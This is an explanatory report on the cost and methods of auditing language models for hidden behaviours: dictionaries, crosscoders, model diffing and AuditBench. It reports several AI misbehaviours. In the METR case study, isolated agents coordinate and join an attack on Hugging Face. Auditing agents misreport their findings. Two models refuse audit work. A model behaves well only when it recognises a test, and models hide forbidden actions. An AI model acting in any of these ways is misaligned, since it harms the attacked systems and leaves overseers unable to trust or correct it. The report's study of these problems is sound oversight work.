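The computing fits easily into 31 days. For Gemma 2 9B, 16 H100 processors would train one set of wide dictionaries in about five days, and auditing agents finish a run in hours. Human review takes longer. A full map of the model would need 4,650 hours of review, which is a month's work for about 26 people or 12 days' work for around 70. If an agent retests the flags first, the review shrinks to about 290 hours, which two people can do in a month. One person can check the guesses from 16 runs of an investigator agent in less than a week.

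Auditors could also start earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside experts work inside the companies as embedded evaluators. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training. They could then examine a model before it is finished, but they would have to recheck their findings on the final version.

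Developers can also move the schedule. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safety and security. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a substantial delay in an industry where a few months often separate the leading US companies. But the delay doesn't lengthen the time between the end of training and release. Amodei's proposed legislation could lengthen it by requiring independent testing and letting regulators block a release.

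### What an auditor can reuse

The dictionaries for the base version of Gemma 2 9B also work on its chat version, so an auditor who has finished the base version could reuse the dictionaries and most of the labels for the chat version. The auditor would still need to find which features fire more, less or in new situations. One pass over 8 billion tokens would supply the data and cost about $340.

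A dictionary trained only on the base model has no features for concepts that the model learned during fine-tuning. A crosscoder, which is a single dictionary trained on two models at once, deals with this. Both models read the same text. If $x^A$ and $x^B$ are their activations on the same token, the crosscoder computes one shared list of features and rebuilds each model's activations from it:

$$f = \sigma(W^A x^A + W^B x^B + b), \qquad \hat{x}^A = D^A f + c^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = D^B f + c^B$$

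Each feature $j$ therefore has two directions, $d_j^A$ in the old model and $d_j^B$ in the new one. The usual training loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a penalty on $f_j(\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|)$, summed over the features. Afterwards the auditor compares the lengths of the two directions:

$$r_j = \frac{\|d_j^B\|}{\|d_j^A\| + \|d_j^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature, and a value near 1 means only the new model does. The two models' neurons don't have to match, so in principle the method also works on separately trained models, where an ordinary dictionary can't be reused.

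A crosscoder has twice as many parameters as a single dictionary of the same width. Crosscoder training for all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B and its chat version would cost about $9,500, compared with $4,700 for one set of wide dictionaries. The auditor would save money later by labeling and checking fewer features. If 5 percent of the features turned out to be new, there would be about 275,000 to label and check instead of 5.5 million, which would cost about $3,600 instead of $71,000.

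The comparison can make a shared concept look new, because the penalty applies to each model's direction separately and training can shrink one to zero when the concept is present but weak in that model. It can also miss a change in behavior, and this second error matters more in an audit. For example, the AuditBench model that praises only Anthropic researchers comes from a base model that can already praise people, so it may have no new feature, only an old one that fires under a new condition.

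### Searching only the differences

Model diffing can also work on the weights or the outputs instead of features. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests one method of each kind on AuditBench.

The first method, SVD rank truncation, starts from the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits that change into simple patterns, ordered by size:

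$$W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

The method keeps only the first pattern. If the planted behaviour accounts for most of the change, this preserves the behaviour and removes much of the rest. The calculation should take well under an hour for a model the size of Gemma 2 9B.

The second method, adversarial decoding, needs only the two models' scores for each possible next token. It exaggerates the differences between the two sets of scores, so words the fine-tuned model has learned to avoid can appear in its replies. The researchers found that it also works without the base model if the auditor compares against a version prompted to behave safely.

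SVD rank truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on models that learned their behaviour from invented documents, but stayed near the baseline on models that learned it from example conversations. Adversarial decoding matched SVD rank truncation. Sheshadri and colleagues had already found that behaviour learned from documents was easier to audit with prompting and most interpretability tools, so diffing seems to share a weakness with those methods. Unplanned behaviour is probably more like behaviour learned from conversations, since a developer's later training consists largely of conversations and rewards. That training also changes many things at once, so the largest pattern may be unrelated to the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

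*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a comparison model differently. The researchers train 3 to 25 percent of a suspect model's parameters to make it show a particular behaviour. A model with that behaviour already hidden in it starts to show it more readily than a clean model does. The method told the two models apart in each of five purpose-built pairs, and distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. The difference disappeared when the researchers trained too many parameters, presumably because any model can learn a behaviour if enough of it changes. The auditor has to name each behaviour beforehand and pay for a short training run to test for it.

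### The bill for one investigation

The best public figure for the cost of an investigation run largely by AI comes from the investigation of an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, tried to find out what had happened.

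The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from more than 70,000 messages and files. They studied what the agents wrote and did, and didn't examine any model's internals. They used roughly $400,000 in API credits, or about $300 per transcript, and OpenAI supplied the credits for free.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, a person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 130,000 hours to read them all, or 65 working years. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, many of which managed other agents. OpenAI had to raise their usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million.

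The three investigators spent six days on site between 29 July and 16 August and published on 26 August. Even if they had all worked full time for those four weeks, their labour would have cost about $48,000 at $100 an hour, an eighth of what the agents cost. The work took nearly as long as the average gap between Anthropic's releases in early 2026, and it covered one incident that was already known. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

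METR reports several problems with the agents' work. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. The agent analysing the submission didn't make clear that it was deceptive, and a second agent, asked to review the case, thought the first might have overstated how concerning it was.

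The investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts, and estimated that the agents in their dataset had sent well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. They tested their reconstructed timestamps against 20 exact ones from OpenAI. When the program that sorted messages by topic couldn't reliably separate two kinds of cheating, they merged the two categories. But short excerpts were hard to interpret without their context, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, so the investigators often had to trust the agents' conclusions.

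METR also couldn't rule out that the agents it used for the investigation were lying. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating itself. METR saw no specific case of lying but isn't confident it would have caught one. It thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that the investigation would have been impossible without the agents in the time available.

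In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had already labelled. They report that with a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the best models caught nearly all cases of cheating on a task and about 80 percent of cases in which a model hid its abilities. Two of Anthropic's newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to audit the transcripts. Hall and Thompson consider AI auditors very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not good enough where missing even a few cases would be serious.

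A false alarm rate of 5 percent is manageable for transcripts but not for millions of features. On the 2,100 transcripts of the light pre-release audit described earlier, it would produce at most about 105 false alarms, which a person could review in 18 hours. On 5.5 million features, it would produce 275,000, which would take a person about 23 years to review.

### The budget for Gemma 2 9B

The table totals the costs of the running example, using the prices, review times and wage from earlier sections. The low case is an audit that starts from questions. It includes one activation oracle, 16 investigator runs, a person to check the 160 guesses, and agent-written explanations of five circuits. The high case adds a map of the whole model, with dictionaries trained at five settings, labels for 5.5 million features, fuzzing and detection for each label, a person reading all 27,900 flags, and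 explanations of 100 circuits.

The yearly figures assume 12 releases, roughly Anthropic's rate in early 2026. The last column assumes that three are new base models and nine are fine-tuned versions of them, and that only 5 percent of the features in each fine-tuned version need new labels, checks and review. The split between base and fine-tuned models is a guess, because Epoch's data don't show which models share a base.

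| Cost | Low, one release | Low, one year | High, one release | High, one year | High, one year with reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader or dictionaries | $30 | $360 | $22,000 | $264,000 | $69,000 |
| Labels and checks | None | None | $71,000 | $853,000 | $245,000 |
| Agents for searches and circuits | $730 | $8,800 | $14,000 | $168,000 | $168,000 |
| People reviewing flags and guesses | $2,700 | $32,000 | $468,000 | $5.6 million | $1.6 million |
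| People working on circuits | $4,000 | $48,000 | $80,000 | $960,000 | $960,000 |
| Total | $7,500 | $90,000 | $655,000 | $7.9 million | $3.1 million |

People account for about 90 percent of the cost in the low case and 84 percent in the high case. Reuse cuts the yearly cost of the high case by 60 percent, mostly because there are fewer flags to read, but the share spent on people stays the same.

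Letting an agent retest the flags before anyone reads them would lower the high case to about $230,000 per release and people's share of that cost to about half. The audit would also miss more of the features that matter. People accounted for a much smaller share of METR's costs, perhaps a tenth, because the investigators accepted a great deal that they couldn't check.

These prices are for a small model, and the high estimate could be many times larger for a frontier model. The low estimate would grow less because the number of guesses to check doesn't depend on model size, although running the model would cost more.

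Large developers can probably afford either case for a model of this size. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, and the high case without reuse would take about 4 percent of that amount. Accenture may be less independent as an evaluator, though, because Anthropic will pay it directly for the work and the two companies already do business together.

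### When a general theory would pay

A general theory of how language models work could replace part of each audit. It would be a fixed cost, and it pays for itself if

$$F < N \times s$$

where $F$ is the cost of finding the theory, $N$ is the number of models it covers, and $s$ is the saving on each audit.

If the theory took 20 researchers five years at $100 an hour, it would cost $20 million before computing. If it then saved the entire cost of a high-case audit, it would pay for itself after 31 models, or about two and a half years of releases. With reuse, the average high-case audit costs about $257,000, and break-even comes after 78 models. In the low case, it would take nearly 2,700 models, or more than two centuries at the same pace. If the project had only a one in five chance of success, these break-even numbers would be five times larger.

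Several developers could share the theory. Epoch's index covers 168 models released since January 2023, or about four a month, and at that rate developers would release 31 models in about eight months. But if one developer paid for the theory by itself and published the results, it would also be paying for its competitors' audits.

$F$ is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because nobody knows whether any amount of money would be enough. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the podcast interviewer Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability research is probably dead, and that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. $N$ is uncertain because a theory built on today's models might not apply to models with a different design. Even for models trained in the same way, the evidence is mixed on whether the same neurons, features and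 circuits recur.

If agents become good enough to review flags without people, per-model audits get cheaper and the saving $s$ from a theory shrinks. With the agent retest, for example, break-even in the high case rises from 31 models to 87. The agents may miss more than anyone has measured, because all the detection rates come from planted behaviours or from problems that people already knew about.

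The formula also leaves out the most valuable thing a theory might do, which is to find problems that audits miss. Suppose again that a model has a 10 percent chance of hiding a problem that would cost its developer $10 million. Raising the detection rate from 42 to 91 percent would be worth $490,000 per model. That is 65 times the cost of a low-case audit, so the argument for a theory holds even if audits are cheap, provided the theory improves detection that much. Nobody has shown that one would.

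### What two laboratories chose

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks in favour of problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team's reasons are that AI is progressing fast and there are new things to work on, and that the field's useful results so far have come from a very incomplete understanding of models. It thinks near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, but doesn't rule out that others might succeed with more time.

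The team is critical of its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving how accurately they reconstructed activations from few features, and concedes that it couldn't say what a better score meant in practice. It learned more from tests on concrete tasks. For example, it had predicted that detectors built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team now recommends that researchers start with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probes, and design new ones only when those have failed.

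Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its usual tests found no misaligned behaviour, because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8 percent, which changed what Anthropic knew about the model before its release. The team had to find only one direction, instead of labelling millions, because it already suspected what was wrong.

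One commenter objected that important breakthroughs rarely come from people who ask in advance how their work will pay off, noting that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of theirs. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The disagreement is about $F$ and $N$. If nobody can foresee what a theory will cost or cover, we can't use the break-even formula to decide whether to look for one.

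Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. The team used to aim mainly to fully understand a model's mechanisms, but it now favours work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside more basic research on how models think and generalise (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). At 12 releases a year, 6 to 18 months covers 6 to 18 models, too few to recover the $20 million cost of a theory even if it saved the whole cost of a high-case audit for each model.

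Lindsey's team wants tools that monitor a model's activations during training and use, because models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning, and reading their output may therefore reveal less and less. Anthropic found this in Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's investigators depended on written reasoning throughout their work on the Hugging Face attack.

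The other reason is that Anthropic's models, like other developers', have misbehaved in ways that need explaining, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted, which transcripts may not show. Such an inquiry starts from a known event and a few transcripts, so it avoids most of the cost of a full map. But it begins only after the harm that a pre-release audit is supposed to prevent.
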